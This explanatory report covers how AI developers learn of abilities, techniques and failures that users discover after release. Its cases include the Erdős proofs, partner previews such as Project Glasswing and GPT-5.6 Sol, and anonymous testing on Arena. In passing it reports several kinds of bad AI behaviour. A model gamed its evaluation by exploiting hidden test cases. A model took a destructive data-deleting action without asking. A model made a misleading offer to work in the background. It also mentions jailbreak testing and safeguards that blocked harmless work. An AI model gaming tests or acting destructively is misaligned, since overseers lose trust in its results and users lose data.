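# How AI developers learn what users discover about their models

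## What users discover after release and how developers can hear of it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test an AI model before they release it and report the main results in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known risks. After release, users start to find things that are missing from the card. Someone gets the model to do a task nobody had seen it do, finds a way of asking that produces much better answers, or runs into a fault. Such a finding is a user discovery if the developer had not already reported it. Developers have good reasons to want to hear of these discoveries, because an unreported ability can be valuable or dangerous and an unreported fault may already be hurting people. But users usually make them in private conversations with a model, so developers can easily miss them.

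One discovery that did become public dates from April 2026. Liam Price, a 23-year-old hobbyist in England, gave an open mathematics problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, a model that OpenAI offers to paying ChatGPT subscribers. The problem, number 1196 on a website that collects the questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős had defined a score for such sets and guessed that the highest possible score falls to exactly one as the numbers in a set get larger. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral thesis, had tried this one and got stuck. Price did not know this history. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he was giving the model Erdős problems on an idle Monday to see what it came up with,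 and that a single prompt produced a proof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up.

Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such a proof. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate he often worked with, who saw that it was unusual and alerted experts. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, noticed that the model had not started with the same standard moves as everyone who had worked on the problem before. Castelvecchi (2026) explains in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people had begun by translating the question into the language of probability, while the model kept the original wording and still ended up connecting the numbers to probability. Barreto then used software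 to translate the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

On 28 April OpenAI (2026) announced on the social network X that its model had helped to solve an Erdős problem open for 60 years. It is unclear from the press accounts how the company first heard of the solution. It could have learned of it from the public website where the proof was posted, or from the forum there, where Tao was discussing the proof and Barreto was saying that he would soon join OpenAI's science team. Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Harmonic had approached him after his earlier results. It seems more likely that OpenAI heard through people who follow the forum than through its own record of the chat, since nothing in Price's prompt marked it as special.

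### Why tests before release miss things

Tests before release "can only test for issues we think to look for", according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers hazards that people had identified before they wrote tests for them. These include chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk of serious misalignment, meaning that the model acts against the intentions of the people it works for.

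Users have no such list. When Tamkin and colleagues sorted a million conversations by task, the largest category, building web and mobile apps, made up only a little over a tenth. The broad categories contained thousands of narrower groups, including dream interpretation, running tabletop role-playing games and modelling traffic flow.

People also use models with their own files and software, and some faults only show up there. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request didn't specify whether to clear some cells or remove whole rows. The model wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or making a backup, and the user found out by running it and losing the data. A tester who only read the code could easily have approved it. Another user received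 eight replies in a row that all ended by asking whether the model should go on. Any one of those replies would probably do well in a test that scores single answers.

Some discoveries depend on users' expertise. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on a problem that came up while he was writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved it about three weeks after the model's release. Anthropic's testers could hardly have tried the problem, because it came from Knuth's unfinished book. Many other specialists also use these models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) reports that more than a million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics.

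Rarity makes things worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations will meet it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

so the testers have a chance of under 10 percent. A million conversations with real users will contain about ten cases. Even the 10 percent is generous, because it assumes that the testers' conversations resemble the users'. If the test includes nothing like the Excel request, running it for ten times as long won't help.

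But developers can catch up quickly once they know where to look. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős website, was surprised in spring 2026 that most of the new AI results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though the companies had better ones in-house. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the companies then realised that Bloom's list could serve as a benchmark. In May a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each, and OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of the best-known Erdős conjectures.

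### Abilities, techniques and failures

User discoveries come in three kinds, and a developer will want to do something different about each.

The first is a new ability. The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models by pasting in a piece of her unpublished writing and asking who wrote it. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument), she reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. It also named her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she had written 15 years before. A year earlier, users had found that ChatGPT could work out where a photograph was taken (PetaPixel, *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo*, 2025). When users find an ability like these, the developer needs to know how reliable it is and what people could do with it.

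A technique is a way of drawing out an ability, and using prompting, tools or training to get a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. Price and Barreto noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem once they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Price also pasted each solution into a fresh chat, asked the model to check it, and repeated this until he had a workable solution. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who has since joined OpenAI, solved an open problem in optimisation with ChatGPT over three evenings. He corrected the model's errors himself, kept the sound steps in a growing prompt and dropped the dead ends.

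Techniques that users discover matter to a developer partly because they change what its old test results mean. A model that failed a test with plain prompting may pass it with a better method, which means the system card understated what the model could do. Something similar happened with a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian had published with a colleague in 2019 and never managed to prove. Two hobbyists, Price and Barreto, were the first to get a solution, using GPT-5.4 Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI, which had included the problem in a benchmark of unsolved questions, then tested other models on it with its own standard set-up. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all solve it at least some of the time. One reader objected that this was "Clever Hans territory", after the horse that seemed to do sums but was really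 reading its questioner's body language. That worry is fair when one person coaxes one answer out of one model, but it is much weaker here because Epoch AI got the same result from three companies' models with its own set-up.

The third kind covers failures and misuse. The Excel macro is a failure. In another, from Sheahan's collection, the model offered to work in the background and kept a user waiting for hours before it replied that it couldn't. Misuse can harm someone else even when the model works just as the user wishes. In one of Sheahan's examples, the model polished a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. It can be hard to separate a new ability from a misuse. Piper expects that within a year or two an employer will be able to paste in an anonymous review and learn which former employee wrote it, using the same skill that she tested on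 herself.

### What has to happen before the developer knows

A developer learns of a user's discovery only if it leaves a trace where the developer may look, someone recognises it as new, and someone reproduces it.

The most common trace is the conversation log, the stored record of what a user sent and what the model answered. Logs arise when people use the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT, and when another company's software calls the model through the API, the interface developers offer for that purpose. Under some business contracts, the developer stores nothing after the model answers. Even when a log exists, it can omit what the user discovered. If the Excel user had closed the window without replying, the log would contain a request and a plausible macro, with no sign of the lost data. Posts and complaints are also traces, but whether people leave them depends on what they found.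 Someone with a new proof wants credit for it, but a scammer will keep their method secret, and someone with a prompt that gives them an edge at work may do the same.

The second condition is that the developer has permission to use the conversation and can reach it. Sheahan analysed only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use them to improve its models. Tamkin and colleagues' usage figures exclude business customers and API users, so they would not include a discovery an engineer made inside a company's own software. Developers need no such permission to read a public post, but plenty of discussion about models is not public. Price and Barreto met on a Discord server, a members' chat room, and if they had shown the proof only to friends there, OpenAI might never have heard of it.

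Recognizing a discovery is probably the hardest step. Price himself did not know what he had. The proof as ChatGPT wrote it was, in Lichtman's words, "actually quite poor", and an expert had to work out what it meant. To an analyst without that training, the log would have looked like any other chat where somebody pastes in a famous problem and gets a confident answer. Bloom complains that people post proofs of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read.

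People also often overstate what a model has done. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333, which he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Two months earlier, OpenAI's vice president for science had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but later deleted the post because the model had found answers that were already on the internet (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*).

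Finally, someone has to reproduce the result, because models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next and a user's settings can influence the answer. Piper had a friend repeat her test on his own computer, and she also ran it through the API, to rule out the possibility that Claude was reading her name from her account. One of her readers at first got only other writers' names, then noticed that most of them came from a list of favourite authors in their account settings. After deleting the list, the reader consistently got Piper. A proof is easier to confirm, because a correct proof stays correct however the model found it. But verifying it in Lean doesn't show how often GPT-5.4 Pro would find it again, which a developer needs to know to judge what the model can do.

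Since a discovery has to meet all four conditions, their probabilities multiply. Here is an example with invented numbers. Say half of all discoveries leave a trace, 40 percent of those traces lie where the developer may look, someone recognises one in ten of these as new, and half of the recognised ones get reproduced:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01

One discovery in a hundred reaches the developer, although each step has at least a one-in-ten chance of success. Each figure is the chance that a discovery passes a step once it has passed the earlier ones, so the steps need not be independent. The least likely step leaves the most room for improvement. Perfect recognition would multiply the number of discoveries that reach the developer by ten, while perfect reproduction would only double it.

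A developer is more likely to hear of a discovery when many users make it. If a hundred users each have a 1 percent chance of reaching the developer, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With ten users it is just under 10 percent. So the developer will tend to hear about common discoveries and miss rare ones. But this calculation assumes that the users' chances are independent, which often isn't true. If everyone who encounters a certain fault works for customers whose logs the developer isn't allowed to read, the developer may be no more likely to hear of it from a hundred users than from one.

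Developers try to catch more of what users discover at several points, beginning before release. They give partners and outside testers early access, and some put unnamed models on public comparison sites, where visitors judge answers without knowing which model produced them. Once a model is out, developers can pay outsiders to report problems, collect ratings, interview users, compare two versions on live traffic and follow what people post in public. They can also study their own logs, though data protection law restricts which conversations they may keep and examine. AI law can also require a provider to keep monitoring a product after release. Within those limits, a developer can summarise usage without reading individual chats, as Anthropic does with Clio, if it can keep private details out of the summaries. It can also investigate accounts that it suspects of abuse. When people download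 a model and run it themselves, the developer gets no logs and has to learn about its use in other ways. The developer then has to turn what it learns into something useful, such as a better prompt, a user guide or material for training the next model.

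## Giving partners and testers access before release

Before launch, a developer can give a nearly finished model to a limited number of outsiders to get a first sense of what users will discover. These testers use the model for their own purposes, as later users will, so they can find things that the developer's tests leave out. Their findings are also easier to act on, because the developer can still adjust the model, change its safeguards or delay the release.

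### Setting up a preview

The choice of testers greatly affects what the developer learns, because testers mostly find what their own work leads them to. If a model is dangerous, the developer may have few testers to choose from. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When the company offered access to about 150 more organisations in June 2026, each had to meet its security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

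The two sides then agree on what each may disclose and what the developer may store. Developers usually want to keep an unreleased model secret, and a partner that uses the model to examine its own code doesn't want outsiders to learn about security flaws in that code. A developer that can read stored conversations may notice things that no tester reports. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required all traffic, including that of business customers, to be stored for 30 days, and promised to use the data only for safety. Under those terms, its staff can look for attacks and for safeguards that block harmless requests. They can't search the logs for prompting techniques that help with ordinary work, so they will learn of those only if a partner tells them.

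Partners also need to know what to report. A developer that only asks for feedback will probably get praise, along with complaints that its engineers can't reproduce. A usable report includes the exact prompt, the model version and settings, the answer, and how often the result recurred when the tester tried again. Asking about abandoned projects is also worthwhile, since partners have little reason to write those up on their own.

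The preview should last long enough for people to get past first impressions and still leave time for repairs. If it lasts four weeks, and a typical problem takes two weeks to reproduce and fix, a report that arrives in the third week is too late unless the developer moves the launch. Somebody with authority over the launch therefore has to see the reports. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes a route for reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Staff reproduce each new jailbreak, judge how serious it is, fix it and add it to their regular tests. It is less obvious where a report of a new ability should go. If a partner mentions it only to its account manager, the people writing the system card may never hear of it.

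### Companies, experts or volunteers

Commercial partners bring problems that a developer couldn't invent. The payments company Stripe tried Fable 5 before its release on a codebase of 50 million lines, and reported that the model completed in a day a migration that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how Fable 5.1 found the cause of a rare crash in the internal systems of the investment firm Millennium, which the firm's engineers had been unable to explain for several years. But both stories come from launch announcements, and Anthropic doesn't mention how many other hard problems the two companies tried without success.

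Experts on a particular risk are better at recognising a bad result. METR, a research organisation that measures how long AI models can work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the model so often reached correct answers through shortcuts, such as using hidden test cases, that METR couldn't give it a clear score. The model could handle tasks of about 11 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A company that just wanted its tests to pass might have accepted the same behaviour. But experts look for the hazards they already study, much as the developer's own testers do.

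Volunteers can provide many varied examples of how people use a model, and the developer can learn from these without relying on testers to recognise what is worth reporting. In 2023, OpenAI gave more than a thousand alpha testers access to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, for three months. It then sampled their traffic to see how they used the model to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep out bots. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that a fifth of the sampled prompts asked for general descriptions or explanations of an image, with questions like "who is this?". On closer inspection, OpenAI also found requests for diagnoses and treatment recommendations, and it used what it learned to refine its tests and safeguards.

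People who sign up early are probably keener and more skilled than the average user, so volunteers aren't a representative sample either. OpenAI has since proposed an opt-in alpha phase for its users, and a developer can combine all these groups. If it has to choose, it will probably learn the most new techniques from companies and get the best warnings about dangerous abilities from experts, while volunteers are more likely to run into everyday failures.

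### The GPT-4 launch partners

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published accounts of companies that had already been using it, including Stripe. Early that year, Stripe had asked 100 employees to stop their normal work and think up features that GPT-4 could support. They listed 50 possible uses, and after testing them Stripe considered 15 of the prototypes strong candidates for its platform, according to OpenAI's *Stripe* (2023). Tong reported 14 prototypes in progress in the Reuters article *Fintech startup Stripe integrating OpenAI's new GPT-4 AI*.

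Stripe needs to know what its customers' businesses do. Its staff used to work this out from the customers' websites, which can be slow when a site is deliberately vague, as a nightclub's might be. When employees checked GPT-4's summaries of these businesses by hand, they found cases where the model was right and the human reviewers had been wrong. GPT-4 could also identify accounts on Stripe's Discord forum that the company's fraud team should look into, using only the syntax of their posts.

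OpenAI could hardly have discovered either ability in this form without Stripe's staff and their knowledge of Stripe's customers. OpenAI used the results in a customer story, but it is unclear whether they changed anything else at OpenAI. The story contains no figures on how many summaries Stripe checked or how often the model did better, so OpenAI would have had to run its own test to know how good GPT-4 was at summarizing. The story also leaves out the ideas that Stripe dropped, which might have taught OpenAI more about the model's limits.

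*OpenAI B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes* also lists the online teaching charity Khan Academy, which explored GPT-4 in a "limited pilot program", and the language-learning app Duolingo, which used it for conversation. It is unclear what either found that OpenAI had not already reported, or what OpenAI did with their findings.

Much more is public about Be My Eyes, a Danish start-up whose app connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers. It began testing an assistant based on GPT-4 with a few employees in February 2023. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* reports that one early user got through a railway system with point-by-point directions from the model. It also reports the company's early finding that GPT-4 could summarise the search results on a cluttered shopping page, which a screen reader would have read line by line.

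From March to early August, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the assistant. Be My Eyes received feedback on more than 10,000 of their sessions, then began admitting people from a waiting list. By September, according to OpenAI's system card, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes' *Announcing 'Be My AI'* (2023) reports over 19,000 testers.

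The testers complained that the model made basic mistakes in a matter-of-fact tone. It told one of them that a menu included an item that wasn't on it. A blind diner, unable to check the menu by sight, might well have tried to order it. OpenAI reports that errors became rarer and less severe during the test and that the model got better at reading printed text, but gives no figures. Be My Eyes warned its users not to rely on the assistant for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street, and let them switch to a human volunteer at any point.

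The testers also repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, both their own and those of people they met. OpenAI was wary of this because of privacy law and the risk of biased answers. The testers were objecting to a restriction rather than a fault in the model. The restriction denied them information that sighted people get by looking around or in a mirror. OpenAI responded by designing safeguards that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone. This is probably the clearest case from the GPT-4 launch of early testers changing a developer's plans. These testers had different needs from most OpenAI staff, and they had months to make their point.

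### GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos

Worries about cyberattacks have since made some previews smaller and stricter. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to about 20 customers that the US government had approved. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that an executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI went along with the request but said this kind of approval should not become the long-term default.

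OpenAI wanted to find out, among other things, whether its new safeguards would interfere with legitimate work. Security is difficult because someone fixing a flaw and someone exploiting it may start with the same questions. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Because the safeguards can also obstruct harmless users, OpenAI added an option to retry a prompt on a less capable model. Complaints from the preview may have led to this option, but OpenAI doesn't credit them in its explanation. The number of problems the partners reported does not seem to be public.

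Anthropic has published more about its partners. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised them and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners were to share information with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic was to report publicly within 90 days.

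Anthropic published a first report in May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

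Most of these discoveries are about software, and Anthropic learns about its model from them indirectly. For example, several partners told it that they now find bugs more than ten times as fast. Some reports concerned new uses. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Partners also developed techniques. Anthropic collected custom instructions that partners and its own staff had written, and added a tool that maps a codebase and sorts the model's findings. It offered the package to security teams at qualifying customers about six weeks after the project began.

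The partners' figure of 10,000 may overstate the number of serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan open-source software itself, and had people, mostly at outside security firms, check 1,752 of the vulnerabilities the model had rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were high or critical. Anthropic gives no such breakdown for its partners. If their total relied on the model's own ratings and the same proportion held, about 6,200 of the 10,000 would be high or critical. The partners may have already checked theirs, in which case the figure would not need this adjustment.

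In November 2026 Anthropic still limited its newest Mythos model to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams apply through one verification programme and life scientists through another. Much less is public about what the life scientists have found. Anthropic's published protein-design results for Mythos 5 and 5.1 came from its own projects, although it sent the 5.1 designs to two outside organisations for laboratory tests.

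### Few testers and little time

Twenty partners can miss a lot. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a discovery depends on a kind of work that only one organisation in 50 does. If OpenAI had picked its 20 partners at random, the chance that at least one of them did this work would have been

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33.

OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, according to 4o4 AI. With 200 partners, the chance of a discovery rises to about 98 percent. But developers don't pick partners at random. If every partner is a software company or a bank, none of them will make a discovery that depends on hospital work, however many partners there are.

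OpenAI did not name Sol's partners when the preview began, so outsiders could not judge how varied they were. ndurner's *GPT 5.6 release* lists a few individuals who had preview access, among them the immunologist Derya Unutmaz and the management scholar Ethan Mollick, which suggests that the group was not all security companies. Anthropic has admitted that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented among its first Glasswing partners. In June it added 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, which brought in these industries. Widening a programme in stages is a reasonable answer, but the developer does not fully control it. When Mythos 5.1 came out later in the year, only a set of US organisations could use it at first, while Anthropic worked with the government on wider access.

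Time also limits what testers can find. Thirteen days is enough to notice that a safeguard keeps blocking routine work, but it is short for a discovery like the solution to Knuth's problem, which Claude Opus 4.6 found about three weeks after its release. Some people had Sol for longer. Pietro Schirano, who runs the design company MagicPath AI, wrote on the eve of the release that he had been testing it "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had only a brief initial window to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests, but no one had completed one when Anthropic released the model.

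Both companies reply that they start with strict safeguards and loosen them later. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards more cautious than it would have liked. It adjusted them after customers complained, and users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1. This approach works well for a hazard the developer knows about, but it offers much less protection against a dangerous ability that nobody noticed in the preview, since there may be no safeguard for it.

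Developers can also give outsiders access sooner. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that OpenAI was talking to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but had not named a partner or set terms of access.

### Secrecy and the wish to be invited back

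Glasswing began with confidentiality agreements, which the partners had asked for. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports that Anthropic later relaxed the agreements so that partners could share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. Around the same time, Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote in a letter that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

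Confidentiality can help a developer learn about its model, because a company may describe a failure more frankly if its competitors won't read about it. But testers who can't compare notes may each dismiss a fault as a fluke even though all of them have seen it. Secrecy also means that everyone else learns about the findings later. Anthropic holds back the details of its partners' findings until patches are widely in use, and by convention researchers wait 90 days before they disclose a new vulnerability. These delays are sensible because an early description would help attackers.

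Developers have published figures for partners, test sessions and software vulnerabilities. But they don't seem to publish how many findings about the model itself came from early testers, how many of those were new to the developer, or how many changed or delayed a launch. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether a preview with 200 partners reveals much more about a model than one with 20.

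Testers may also go easy on a model because they want access to the next one, but the public evidence for this is weak. Just before Sol's release, Axios noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI's own employees and that independent review was limited. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it published "a selection" of comments from customers with early access. Comments chosen by the company could all be positive even if every tester was frank in private. Some testers do criticise models publicly. METR reported Sol's shortcuts, and blind people who tested GPT-4V complained about both its mistakes and its restrictions, though complaining may have been easier because they dealt with Be My Eyes rather than OpenAI.

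Developers have tried to make their evaluators more independent, with mixed results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found, but the company's announcement ten days later was less specific. Anthropic is bringing in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and will pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Constantin points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't yet exist for this purpose.

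Developers probably learn more by relying less on what testers choose to report. OpenAI did this in 2023 by sampling its alpha testers' traffic, though a developer can do so only if its partners let it keep and read their logs. A developer can also leave its name off the model, as with the unnamed previews on public comparison sites, so that testers don't know which developer they would be pleasing.

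## Testing unnamed models on public comparison sites

The best-known site for testing unnamed models is Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023 under the research organisation LMSYS. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models chosen by the site and labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or both bad. The names appear only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so visitors can't judge a model by its reputation.

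### Entering a model under a code name

In March 2024, LMSYS published rules for anonymous tests of unreleased models (LMSYS, 2024). Within weeks, visitors to its site found a model called "gpt2-chatbot" and guessed that OpenAI had made it. A later model with a similar name turned out to be a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules for testing unreleased models. A model counts as unreleased if the public cannot download it or use it through an API or service. Arena gives it an anonymous label and enters it in ordinary battles, always against a public model. The test lasts until the rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then sends the developer the results privately and takes the model off the site. Developers may test several variants.

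Arena also shares the conversations with the developer, and these are more useful than the votes for learning what users have discovered. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer that serves its model through its own API can collect every prompt the model receives. However, developers whose models ran on another company's servers often had to rely on public data or ask for 20 percent of the data about their models. Visitors also post striking answers on social media, along with guesses about who made the model, and the developer can read these without revealing that it made the model.

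### What a rating measures

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates how strong competitors are from the results of their pairwise contests. It works on the same scale as chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that a visitor prefers A is

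P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Solving for the lead gives R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)). A model that wins 55 percent of its battles against another therefore leads it by 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points.

To tell 55 percent from 50, the developer needs a margin of error of no more than 5 percentage points. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, and leaving out ties, that takes

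1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385 votes.

This is a bare minimum, because a model whose true win rate is 55 percent will score below 55 in about half of all tests of that size. An 80 percent chance of detecting its lead requires about 780 votes. Both figures assume that votes are independent, although one person can cast many. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or 22 rating points.

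But even a precise rating doesn't tell a developer what its model can newly do. Imagine two new models that each win 55 percent of their battles against an old one. One of them is slightly better at everything. The other is no better than the old model on nine prompts out of ten, but always wins on the tenth because it can do something the old model can't:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

Both models get the same 35 points. If only one prompt in a thousand calls for the new ability, the lead shrinks to about a third of a point, and detecting it would take nearly four million votes.

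Visitors may also prefer an answer for the way it is written. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to appeal to human voters. The site said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a special version (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the downloadable version and published more than 2,000 battles so the public could see what visitors had voted for.

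A developer looking for new abilities therefore has to read conversations. It could sort the prompts by topic and start with topics where the new model wins unusually often or visitors reject both answers. Sorting only helps it decide where to look. If 1,000 votes are spread evenly over 50 topics, each gets 20, which leaves a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

### Nano-banana

In late July 2025, a team at Google was about to test an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but had no code name for it. Marini (2026) recounts in *How Nano Banana got its name* that a colleague messaged the product manager Naina Raisinghani at 2:30 a.m. to ask for one, and she combined two of her nicknames to make "Nano Banana". The model appeared on LMArena in early August.

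Before Google admitted making the model, users noticed that it could edit a photograph while keeping the person recognisable, and could combine several images. Some called it a "Photoshop killer". According to LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?*, the model drew more than 2.5 million votes and led the ranking by 171 points, the largest lead in the site's history. By the formula above, it would have won about 73 percent of its battles against the runner-up. Google released it on 26 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini, adding powerful new AI image model* (2025).

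Google used the publicity by keeping the nickname, colouring a button yellow and putting a banana emoji in its app. Marini calls the reaction an early sign of a hit, but doesn't mention any change to the model that came from what visitors found. Google would have needed far fewer than 2.5 million votes to know that people liked the model, so the extra battles were useful mostly for their prompts. Google still may not have been able to predict from those prompts what people would do with the model. Marini describes figurine pictures from Thailand and saree pictures from India as trends that spread once the model was available everywhere, and Google has since studied how people use it.

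### Picking the best of many variants

A developer that tests many variants can mistake luck for quality. Singh and colleagues studied two million battles between 243 models from 42 developers. Most of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site. They also collected a sample of battles from January to March 2025 to count the unnamed models. Meta had 27 in the months before Llama 4's release, and Google had 10. Meta also tested models on the site's separate vision ranking, which brought its total to 43.

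The researchers then entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can publish only the higher score still gains 17 points from that noise.

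The two sides also disagree about how large this gain can get. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another it reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the researchers had themselves chosen the spread of scores in the simulation. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said fresh votes would eliminate it.

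A rough calculation supports Arena if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, their ratings would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 would be rated about 14 points too high on average. With only 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated of 27 would be about 22 points too high. When the variants differ in quality, the developer can gain more, but some of that gain is genuine because visitors prefer the winner. A developer can find out how good its chosen variant is by testing it again and counting only the new votes. Arena now does something similar by marking the score of any model it has tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release.

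Developers that enter more variants also receive more prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received less than a third. Arena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may enter as many variants as the site can handle, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

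### Free models on routing services

People who visit a comparison site are there to compare models, so their prompts may not resemble their daily work. A developer can get prompts closer to that work through a routing service such as OpenRouter, which passes requests from customers' software to many companies' models. OpenRouter offers some unreleased models under code names, free for a limited time, and passes the prompts to the developer. The developer doesn't get votes, because users see only one answer.

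OpenAI tested unnamed models on OpenRouter in spring 2025, including GPT-4.1 under the name Quasar Alpha. OpenRouter's team had about 24 hours to disguise error messages and message labels that could identify OpenAI, according to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025). Enthusiasts still recognised the maker, partly from how the model split text into tokens, the word fragments that models process.

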